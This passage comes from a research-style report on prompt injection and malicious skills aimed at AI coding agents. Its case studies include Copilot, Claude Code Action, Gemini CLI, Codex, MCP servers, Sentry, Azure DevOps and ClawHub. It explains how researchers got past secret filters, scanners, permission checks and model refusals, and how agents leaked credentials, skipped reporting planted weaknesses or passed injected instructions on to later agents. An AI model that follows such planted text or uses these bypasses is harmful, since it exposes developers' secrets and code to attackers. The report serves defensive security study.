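GitHub Copilot Agent was better protected. GitHub had added a filter that removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, a scanner that looked for secrets in outgoing code, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. The filter didn't cover other processes on the same machine, so a shell command could read the secrets from them. The scanner recognized credentials by their usual format and missed them when they were encoded. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub because the agent delivers its work there.

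According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Copilot was also the only one of the three agents that did not start automatically; somebody had to assign the attacker's issue to it. That person would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub's page did not display the hidden part. Guan acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from forks' pull requests by default, so a complete outsider could use the attack on Claude Code Security Review only against a project that had chosen to supply secrets to such pull requests.

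Anthropic rated the severity of its case 9.4 out of 10, blocked the one program Guan had used to list secrets, and expanded its documentation. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to the model's instructions. GitHub called the exposure a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, but had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

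Guan argues that the injection in these cases is not a bug, because an agent has to read titles and issues to do its work. This fairly describes how the text gets in, but it fits the rest of the Copilot attack less well. A filter that protects one process but not the next is an ordinary engineering fault, and GitHub could fix it without making the model better at resisting instructions.

### The permission check in Claude Code's GitHub Action

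The write-access check that had protected most Claude Code users in Daelman's findings could be bypassed. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how the general-purpose Claude Code Action let any GitHub App pass the check. A GitHub App is an identity that software uses to act on the site. The exception was unsafe because anyone, not just a project's administrators, can create an app and use it to open issues on any public repository, including those that have never installed it. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the user was human.

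By default, the action could read and change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed that an issue opened through an app could lead Claude to reveal credentials, which an attacker could exchange for a token with the same permissions. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that run it.

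The attack required both a bug that let a stranger's text into a job meant to accept only trusted users, and a model that followed the instructions in it. RyotaK reported the bug on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

RyotaK also found a problem in an example workflow that Anthropic had published for other projects to copy. The workflow sorted new issues, and it turned off the write-access check so that anyone's issue would trigger it. Anthropic described this setting as risky in its documentation but allowed it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as permission only to edit issues. RyotaK argues that even this is too much, because the permission lets its holder rewrite other people's issues, the Anthropic key is itself valuable, and the action published a summary of its work that anyone could read.

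An attacker could also combine these weaknesses. An outsider who obtained the issue-editing token from the sorting workflow could alter an issue that a trusted user had just written. A second, more powerful workflow would then treat the altered text as that user's. Anthropic stopped publishing the summary by default, made the action ignore text edited after the job was triggered, and removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude starts. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes, and RyotaK published the findings on 1 June. By then, attackers had used a similar misconfiguration against Cline, another coding agent.

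A permissive setting copied from an example workflow is harder to fix than a flaw in the action itself. Anthropic can release a new version of its action, but the setting stays in each project's workflow file until someone at that project removes it. RyotaK therefore advises users to search their workflows for the setting.

The protection of secrets was also incomplete. Microsoft found that it covered Claude's tool for running shell commands but not its tool for reading files, which ran inside the main process and had access to everything that process held. To extract a key, the researchers also had to get past the model's tendency to refuse to reveal one and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets, and they did both in a laboratory test. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.128 on 5 May, six days after the report.

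A later version of the action, 1.0.185, had another flaw in how it determined whose text to trust. Sood explains in *Claude Code Action Bug* that the action checked the permissions of the person who started a job and ignored comments written after the job was started, but it took the person and the cutoff time from two different events. A comment from someone who could sort issues but not change code could therefore enter a job with write access.

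### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Microsoft recommended that maintainers look at GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a newer framework, for ways to isolate untrusted text. That framework also had a security failure in mid-2026. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's agent to disclose data from its private repositories.

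In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at Black Hat, a security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent in its default configuration on its vendor's own repository, so that the vendor could not blame a careless user. In all three agents, one part of the system marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label for a more dangerous purpose.

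Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, finding each new one after Anthropic had patched the last. The first got past 23 checks on commands. The checks treated one option as harmless text, but the program that received it interpreted it as the location of another program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to a shell, and Meged extracted secrets using read commands that ran without approval. The last route used Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude was allowed to contact the site, and its requests could change public download counts.

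Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read them from the parent process, much as in Guan's attack on Copilot. Google gave the finding the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* adds that Gemini CLI also ran code before its sandbox started.

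The Codex attack combined two stages that Li and colleagues had tested separately in AutoRedClaw. OpenAI's workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, the second time with greater privileges. In the first run, the attacker's text got the agent to write malicious instructions into AGENTS.md, which the harness then loaded as trusted guidance in the second. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs. The case shows that an instruction on a public page can reach a more privileged run through the agent's own instruction file, but it does not show how reliably this happens.

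Vendors have patched all the flaws that Meged presented, and PointGuard AI notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the details came out. The findings need not conflict with Daelman's, in which the defaults of Claude Code and Codex kept strangers out, because "default" can mean either an action's built-in check on who may start it or the workflow that a vendor runs and distributes. RyotaK found that Anthropic's own sorting workflow had that check switched off. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* points out that the vendors shipped configurations similar to the ones Novee tested, so other organisations could have inherited the same exposure.

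### GitInject: separating the model from its settings

Each of these disclosures describes a failed combination of model, vendor software and project settings, but not how much each part contributed to the failure. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test such combinations under real conditions. For each test, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the attacker's issue or pull request, lets GitHub run the job and deletes the repository.

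The researchers defined eleven attacks and ran them against workflows for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. Some were meant to steal credentials or list private repositories. Others were meant to make a reviewer overlook a planted weakness, or to run up the owner's bill by provoking long answers. GitInject measured most outcomes by checking what had changed on GitHub. A language model judged whether a reviewer had missed the weakness, and the researchers checked each of those verdicts themselves.

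They tried 23 pairings of attack and workflow, and 15 worked with at least one model. By provider, the attacks worked in three of seven pairings for Claude Code, five of five for Codex, five of eight for Gemini CLI and two of three for Cline. These counts are not a ranking, because the workflows faced different attacks, and two of the five for Codex worked only with GPT-4o mini, a small and old model. The results by model are more informative. They leave out the billing attack and the tests on Cline, and separate text in a pull request or issue from an instruction file that the attacker adds to the proposed changes:

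| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
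| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The right-hand column reflects a design decision by the vendors. To review a pull request, the workflow fetches the project's files with the proposed changes already merged in. If a stranger's pull request adds a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the harness loads it like any other instruction file before the review begins, so the reviewer follows instructions from the person whose work it is reviewing. In one attack, the file contained an instruction to leave certain checks to another team, and Claude did not report a weakness that it had reported when the file was absent.

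GitInject also tested the same instruction by both routes on the same model, a clean comparison that AutoRedClaw lacked. Among the seven models that an instruction file could steer, the instruction worked only through the file in 10 of 14 comparisons and by both routes in the other four. Rewording the instruction made no difference in a check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all 20 paraphrases worked in the file and failed in the pull request description.

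Whether an attack succeeds still depends partly on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks in workflows where older models from the same developers complied, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, did not. The billing attack, which contains no request that looks wrong, succeeded in every workflow, including one running Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers estimated that each malicious pull request cost $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the model refused.

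Project settings account for much of the remaining variation. Isbarov and colleagues tested the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, changing one setting at a time. GitHub's standard step for fetching the code leaves a token on the runner's disk. Turning this off cut the successful attacks from nine to six without affecting any of five ordinary review tasks. Restricting the agent's tools cut them to five, and deleting Markdown files, including instruction files, before the review cut them to three. All three changes together cut them to two but broke one of the ordinary tasks. Ignoring pull requests from outsiders stopped all nine, but that setting is of little use to a project that wants help reviewing outsiders' work.

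Two attacks on Claude Code through instruction files also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, in workflows that the researchers wrote themselves. On Hugging Face, the token theft worked every time from the pull request's description too, but that route failed on GitHub and GitLab.

Running real workflows also avoided errors that a simulation would have made. One attack proposed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers repeated it from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the job. They also tested 69 attack routes against the predictions of three existing simulators, none of which was designed to imitate GitHub's runners. Fourteen of the routes worked on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, predicted four of those but also predicted success for eight routes that failed. The other two simulators missed all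 14.

Each GitInject result is based on five runs per model. In every set of runs on GitHub, the attack succeeded all five times or not at all, but an attack that works 43% of the time could still fail five times in a row. A failure also shows only that the particular wording tried didn't work. The three Claude models resisted all of GitInject's attacks through issue text, but RyotaK and Microsoft both extracted secrets from Claude Code workflows through issue text with instructions tailored to the product. The vendors received the findings before publication and may have changed their products since.

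The researchers also chose some of the settings. They changed the Gemini workflow from its standard trigger to `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning, because the agent would otherwise have had no secrets to leak. They kept the standard trigger for the Claude and Codex reviews but do not explain how those agents obtained their model keys when an outsider's fork started the job. In all the tests, they assume that no maintainer has to approve a run. The results therefore apply to projects that let strangers start an agent without approval, and the count of 30,300 workflow files does not show how many projects do.

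## Instructions arriving through tool servers, logs and web pages

An agent in an automated workflow mostly reads the project and the event that started the job. An agent on a developer's laptop can read much more once the developer connects it to a tool server, including error logs, task boards and company documents. Each connection exposes the agent to text from anyone who can write to the service that the tool server reads.

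### The Model Context Protocol

Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic published in November 2024 and that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later adopted. A company that writes one MCP server for its product can connect the product to many agents. The server may run on the developer's machine or on the company's computers, and some servers come in an installable plugin.

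When a harness connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a definition of each tool, which includes its name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for its inputs, and sometimes annotations about its behaviour. The harness puts these definitions into the model's input. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that the protocol lets the model find and call tools without the user naming one. The harness passes each tool call to the server, which looks something up or changes something in the service behind it. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, as it does with any other tool result.

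Hostile text can enter at two points in this exchange. The first is the tool's description, which is written by whoever runs the server. It normally reaches the model before the user has asked for anything, even if the agent never calls the tool. In April 2025 the Swiss company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led Cursor to disclose private keys. Microsoft (2025) warned that users don't see such instructions, and that the operator of a hosted server can add them after users have started to rely on it, which some researchers call a "rug pull". TechRepublic describes a later example from Microsoft in which a tool's description changes while its name and visible summary stay the same. A finance agent then collects data on unpaid invoices and attaches it to an otherwise routine request,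 and the user sees the task finish normally.

The second point is the tool's result, which can carry injected instructions even when the server is not malicious. Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library connects an agent to GitHub's MCP server and asks for the open issues. The server returns the stranger's report about 29 February exactly as written, including the extra line addressed to AI tools. Checking the server's code or its publisher would reveal nothing wrong, so a developer also has to know who can write the text that the server passes on.

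The protocol's annotations describe a tool's behaviour and do not supply this information. Microsoft (2026) said in April that it was adding them to its Azure DevOps server to mark tools as read-only, destructive or "openWorld", meaning that they deal with things outside the system. A read-only tool that fetches an issue can still bring in an injection. The server writes its own annotations, so the MCP specification directs harnesses not to trust them unless they trust the server.

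### GitHub's server and access to every repository

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated a prompt injection attack through GitHub's official MCP server, using the Claude Desktop app running Claude Opus 4. The test user had one public repository and several private ones. An attacker posted an issue in the public repository, and the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The published text included the names of private projects and personal details such as the user's salary.

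The user was allowed to read the private repositories and to post in the public one, and GitHub checked each request separately against those permissions. The harm came from moving private text into the public repository, which no single check covered. A token that works for all of a user's repositories therefore lets a stranger who can write in the least protected one reach the contents of the rest. The server also met all three of Willison's conditions by itself, since it gave the agent access to private data, text from strangers and a public place to write.

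Claude Desktop asked users to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs pointed out that many choose to allow a tool permanently. The company thought GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server's code. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that the agent cannot read a public issue and then open a private repository. GitHub later added an optional mode in which the server withholds text written in public repositories by people who cannot change the code.

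### Three faults in Anthropic's Git server

A tool server can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. The security company Cyata found three vulnerabilities in the example MCP server that Anthropic maintains for Git, the program that records changes to code. Cyata reported them in June 2025 and published them in January 2026.

| Vulnerability | Fault | Class |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | The tool for creating a repository accepted any folder on the machine | Missing check on a file path |
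| CVE-2025-68144 | Two tools passed their inputs to Git without checking that Git would treat them as plain values | Argument injection |
| CVE-2025-68145 | A setting that was supposed to confine the server to one repository did not check the paths in later requests | Missing check on a file path |

All three are types of input-handling fault that programmers knew about long before language models, and a conventional program sending the same inputs would have triggered them. An outsider could supply those inputs through prompt injection. The server ran on the developer's machine and took requests only from the developer's agent, but the model chose the inputs after reading files and issues that other people had written. Cyata showed that an attacker could even run code if the agent also had a server for writing files.

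Anthropic fixed the faults with releases dated September and December 2025 and removed the tool for creating repositories. These fixes stop the server from accepting dangerous inputs, whatever the model has read. They don't address the GitHub case, because every request there was valid.

### Agentjacking: fake error reports

Error logs are a less obvious place for strangers' text than bug trackers because they look like machine output. Sentry, a widely used error-tracking service, collects reports from software while people are using it. If a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the browser sends Sentry a report using a key called a DSN. Every visitor's browser needs this key, so it is in the page's public code. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them, and Sentry describes it as safe to publish.

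When only developers read error reports, a fake one would merely waste their time. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes what can happen when an agent reads them through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker sends a fake report containing a false remedy that looks like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent follows the remedy and runs a software package the attacker controls. The package has the developer's privileges, so it can access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Tenet calls the attack "agentjacking".

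The attacker needs only the public key, but the victim must have connected an agent to Sentry, asked it to deal with errors and allowed it to run commands. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, a Fortune 100 technology company was among the targets whose assistants ran Tenet's test code.

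These results are good evidence that the attack works on agents as developers configure them in practice, which laboratory studies rarely show. The 85% is harder to interpret because Muncaster gives neither the number of attempts nor the agents' permission settings. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had published a key that an attacker could use to submit a fake report, but many of them may have had no agent reading the reports. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it was unclear whether anyone had used the method in a real attack.

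Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026 and published its findings six days later. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string from Tenet's attack, so a differently worded report could still get through. Sentry's position has some merit, because real error reports also come from strangers' browsers and often contain text those strangers typed, so Sentry cannot reliably tell a real crash from an invented one. Other services have the same difficulty. TechSpective (2026) reports that Cloudflare and Datadog use similar public keys.

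Tenet concludes that the attack can now be stopped only at the moment the agent decides to act. Tenet sells security for autonomous agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but some of its evidence supports it. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Firewalls and monitoring software on the developers' machines raised no alarm, since it is normal for a developer's agent to install a package. But restricting which packages an agent may install, or which addresses it may contact, would also interfere with the attack, without relying on recognizing the fake report.

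### Azure DevOps: hidden text in a pull request

On 21 July 2026 the company Manifold Security published a similar attack on users of Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and planning work. Microsoft offers an MCP server that gives an agent access to an organisation's project data, and suggests that developers use it to ask which pull requests need their review. Reviewing a pull request means reading text that somebody else wrote. *Invisible Ink* (2026) explains that Manifold hid instructions in a comment in a pull request's description. The comment was invisible in a browser, but the agent received it.

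*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the agent used the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data, including data in other projects that the attacker could not open. Manifold tested the attack on GitHub's Copilot CLI and on Claude Code. The attack requires someone who can write a pull request in one project and a reviewer with wider access who points an agent at it. Most Azure DevOps projects are private, so the attacker would often be an insider, a contractor or someone using a stolen account. In the GitHub case, any member of the public could have written the issue.

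Microsoft's server already marked outside text as untrusted in some of its results, but not all. Consistent marking would probably help, although a label only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the text. Microsoft acknowledged the finding but had not issued a CVE or a fix when Manifold published it.

Some users of the server also knew of the risk. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment department, warns that somebody could hide instructions in a bug report or work item. It also says that the server sends no data to outside telemetry or storage services and works within the user's own network and login. This assurance covers only the server program, not the agent, which can read a confidential file through the server and copy its contents elsewhere. Administrators can reduce what an agent could leak by restricting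 the server to certain kinds of content, such as work items or wikis, but a reviewer's agent still needs access to pull requests.

### Web pages and built-in browsers

Greshake and colleagues planted their first instructions in web pages, and coding agents also read web pages to look up documentation or check a site they are building. Several coding tools now have a built-in browser for this purpose. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reports on a class of flaws in these browsers called EMBRACE, which affects Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. If a malicious page opens in the tool's browser, an attacker can use it to steal credentials or read local files, and in some cases to persuade the agent to turn off its own safeguards.

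The last of these consequences is prompt injection, because the page changes what the agent does. The others need not involve the model. An ordinary browser also runs code from untrusted pages, but it has elaborate barriers between that code and the rest of the computer. A weak barrier is more dangerous in a coding tool's browser, which sits next to the developer's files and an agent that can run commands.

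Microsoft found a related danger in AutoGen Studio, a program for building prototypes of agent systems. Developers often run services that accept connections only from their own machine, and assume that outsiders can't reach them. But if an agent on that machine browses the web, a page can reach those services through the agent. In AutoGen Studio, this could let an attacker run code if the developer had set up the prototype without safeguards. Microsoft advises developers to stop treating a machine's internal address as a security boundary once such an agent runs on it.

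### CARI: messages from a program that is already running

In all these cases, the attacker's text was in place before the agent found it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) examines text that a running program sends back while the agent is working with it. Suppose one team runs a company's server software and another uses a coding agent to build the website that depends on it. The server software may legitimately report that it has rejected a request, and why. The first team has no right to change files or read passwords on the second team's machines, but if an error message recommends doing either as a repair, the second team's agent may comply.

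Fu and colleagues call this "direct" injection because the attacker's program sends the text straight to the agent. Under this report's definition it is indirect, because the user did not type the text. The attacker must already control a service that the victim's agent uses, which is a much stronger requirement than finding a public Sentry key.

The researchers built a small to-do list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled the server half of the application and used its error messages to request one of ten harmful actions, such as sending out a secret, installing a package or changing file permissions. All secrets were fake, and data could travel only to the researchers' own mock services. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%) across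 five models running in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. They worked least often on GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%), and the programming language made little difference.

The average depends on the choice of actions, some of which are fairly harmless. The models revealed a network address every time, but an agent might well do that during ordinary debugging. More worryingly, they sent a fake private login key to the attacker's mock service in 98.0% of runs.

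A second experiment shows more about the cause. The researchers put exactly the same text in three places and told the agent to read the relevant document or runtime output each time, so that the model always saw it. They used three harmful actions and ran each 15 times per model and place:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
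| A log about the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message answering the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

GitInject had already found that the same instruction could work in an instruction file and fail in a pull request's description. Placement also mattered here, far more than one would expect if models judged only the content of a request. Part of the difference may come from wording, because text that offers a way to recover from a failure fits an error message better than a document. Even so, a test with planted documents can make an agent look much safer than it is when it debugs a live system.

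Attacks succeeded less often against the commercial products than against the research harness, mini-swe-agent. On the same Python application, the success rates were 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 84.7% and 98.0% for the same models in mini-swe-agent. Both products refused every attempt to change file permissions or add a login key for the attacker. But when the researchers reworded those requests without changing the action, between 33.3% and 46.7% succeeded, so some of the original resistance was a response to particular words. No person approved any action during these runs, so the rates don't apply to a developer who reads each prompt.

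An attacker who controls a running service can also react to what the agent does. In one test, the service chose each message according to the agent's previous action and led all three models tested through three harmful steps in every run. In another, the agent copied an injected instruction into a new project file that a fresh agent later ran, and the instruction passed through five agents this way. Repeated error messages could also keep agents retrying. A successful attack with 100 retries used 12 million tokens on average, compared with about 6,000 for the normal task. The harness had no step limit, which would have capped token use.

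Fu and colleagues tried two written defences. With a general warning that error messages might contain unsafe instructions, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy against specific kinds of action cut the rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the models then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. The policy blocked so much useful work because installing a package or changing a permission can be the right response to an error, depending on who is asking and what that party has authority over. The researchers suggest that the harness should track both, but they did not build or test such a system.

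## Plugins, skills and packages that agents install

Agents encounter issues, error logs and web pages while working. Developers also deliberately install skills and plugins written by other people. If the author of a skill or plugin is malicious, the harness presents the attacker's text to the model as guidance for the job. The bundle often includes code to run, too.

### What the bundles contain

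A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with metadata, such as a description of the skill, followed by instructions in ordinary language (Jia, Liao and colleagues, *SkillJect*, 2026). The folder may also hold scripts, templates and configuration files. The harness first gives the model only the metadata. When a task seems to match it, the model reads the whole file and may run the scripts.

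Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library installs a skill for publishing new versions. The agent loads the skill's description in every session and its full instructions whenever the maintainer asks for a release. A malicious line in the skill can take effect at every release until the maintainer removes it.

OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) describes Codex plugins as packages of skills, app integrations and MCP server settings. Claude Code and Copilot also support hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points in a session, whether or not the model calls them. Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's developer Anysphere published a common plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026.

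Many users find plugins through marketplaces. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that a plugin marketplace is a catalogue file in which each entry gives a plugin's location, often a Git repository. The plugin's author usually controls that repository, so the marketplace may never hold the plugin's code.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator, on *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. Engineers there got skills from public marketplaces, open-source repositories they had copied, and colleagues' projects. These files rarely went through the code review and scanning that the company applied to software libraries.

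### Why a bundle is hard to vet

Ordinary software packages can be malicious too, and scanners miss some of them. But a reviewer can in principle work out what a package will do by reading its code, because the programming language defines what each line means. The effect of a skill's instructions, by contrast, depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else the model has read.

Existing tools also tend to examine only half of the bundle, either the text or the code. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that malicious skills written in Markdown, a simple format for text documents, get past scanners such as Semgrep and Snyk because those look for problems in source code. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores the Markdown and leaves behaviour that exists only in the bundled code to a separate analysis.

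A reviewer who checks both a skill's instructions and its scripts can still miss how they work together. Many legitimate skills include an instruction to run a setup script, and a script that uploads files would be normal in a backup tool. The combination is suspicious in a skill for writing release notes, which has no reason to upload anything. Jia and colleagues argue that scanners may miss attacks that are apparent only from how the instructions, scripts and surrounding project interact. They also cite work showing that harmless skills can look malicious when inspected without their repositories.

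Red Hat (2026) adds that the parts of a Claude Code plugin run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions. A skill may invoke a command, which runs a script, which contacts a tool server, but the user agrees only to the installation. An ordinary package on a developer's laptop often has just as much access, but some of a plugin's steps depend on a model's decisions, so a reviewer can't know in advance which steps will run.

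### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public marketplace for OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Li and colleagues tested with AutoRedClaw. According to HEAL Security, it also carries plugins that work in the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. An OpenClaw agent carried out the audit with the researcher Oren Yomtov, who checked every finding. Koi (2026) attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, a little under 8%.

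The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Some had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own program. Their documentation listed a false prerequisite that installed malware. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a program that recorded what they typed.

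Of the other six skills, two contained working search code with a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the machine when somebody used the skill normally. Three came with a fake login tool, and one was disguised as a weather service but sent out the assistant's stored credentials.

Prompt injection played a small part in these attacks. Koi describes the false prerequisites as steps for the user to carry out, so the main campaign tricked people. An agent with permission to run commands might have followed the same steps. The two backdoors were ordinary malware in the skills' code. A model that ignored every planted instruction would not have protected someone who installed the malware by hand.

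Other counts of malicious skills from the same period vary widely. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites an estimate from Bitdefender. Yang and colleagues cite two more, one from an industry project called ToxicSkills and one from a survey by Liu and others (not the Liu and colleagues behind AIShellJack).

| Count | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first few weeks | About 17% carried malicious payloads |
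| Koi, early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious (just under 8%) |
| ToxicSkills | Public skills on ClawHub | 13.4% had critical security flaws |
| Liu and others | 98,380 from community registries | 157 confirmed malicious by their behaviour (0.16%) |

The ToxicSkills figure includes skills with serious flaws as well as deliberately harmful ones. The survey by Liu and others covered far more skills from several registries and counted only suspected skills whose behaviour confirmed that they were malicious. ClawHub's high percentages are also due in large part to one attacker, who uploaded many near-copies of the same skill under slightly different names. The percentages therefore describe the share of a marketplace's listings that were malicious or seriously flawed at one moment, and a user who chose a popular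 skill may have faced a much lower risk.

There is little evidence about victims. Koi does not say how many infections there were or identify anyone who lost data. But it found that a server behind one of the backdoors was still responding, so at least that attack was live.

In an experiment, the security company AIR built a malicious skill that became popular. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the company used it to take control of more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These counts are AIR's own, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

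Plugin names on ClawHub did not reliably show who had published them either. Manifold Security, which also found the Azure DevOps attack, identified 23 plugins there whose names began with prefixes reserved for trusted organisations. HEAL Security reports that unrelated accounts had published them because ClawHub did not enforce its naming rules consistently.

### How often agents act on hostile skills

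Yang and colleagues tested whether coding agents would follow a malicious skill. Like AIShellJack, their experiment used harmful commands from a public library of security tests. They took 471 commands that target Linux and had six language models each write an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a routine setup step, alongside legitimate skills.

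The researchers placed one file at a time in a repository and asked a coding agent to build a simple web app. They tested Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's open-source Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both agents could act without approval and had two minutes per run. Three small language models then read each transcript and voted on whether the attack had succeeded. The researchers also had a rule for counting an attack as successful despite a vote against it, if the agent had plainly committed itself to the step the attack called for.

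| Measure | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Success by majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Success after the added rule | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Runs in which the agent recognized a danger and refused | 17 | 95 |

Yang and colleagues used an unusually broad definition of success, counting any run in which the agent either ran the command or said it would. A separate check for signs of execution confirmed that the command had run in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the sandbox and to the two-minute limit, which they think usually cut the agent off after it said it would run the command. But they also justify that limit by saying that it gave agents enough time in preliminary runs to invoke or decline the command. The rates are best read as the share of runs in which the agent accepted the command as part of its job. The study can't show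 how many of those runs would have ended in harm.

The measurement is also much more reliable for Gemini CLI than for Qwen Code. On Qwen Code's transcripts, the three judging models gave success rates of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%, and they agreed no more often than chance. Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step and then moved on to the web app without making clear whether it would perform the step. One researcher labelled a sample of 240 transcripts without seeing the models' votes, which gave estimates of 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code. These estimates support the majority vote, although a second human labeller would have made the check stronger.

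When an attack failed, the agent had rarely noticed anything wrong, and it recognized a danger in only about 2% of all runs. More often it overlooked the malicious step or mentioned it without committing to it, and in 74 runs Qwen Code skipped the step as irrelevant to a web app. Qwen Code was most resistant to commands for sending data out, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI. Which model wrote the innocent description made little difference, so an attacker would not need an advanced one.

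Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they tried only one simple way of presenting the commands. But other features of the experiment tend to make the rates higher than they would be in real use. The user's request told the agent to look through the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The skill files were also in the project's repository from the start, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would find them in a marketplace and install them before using them.

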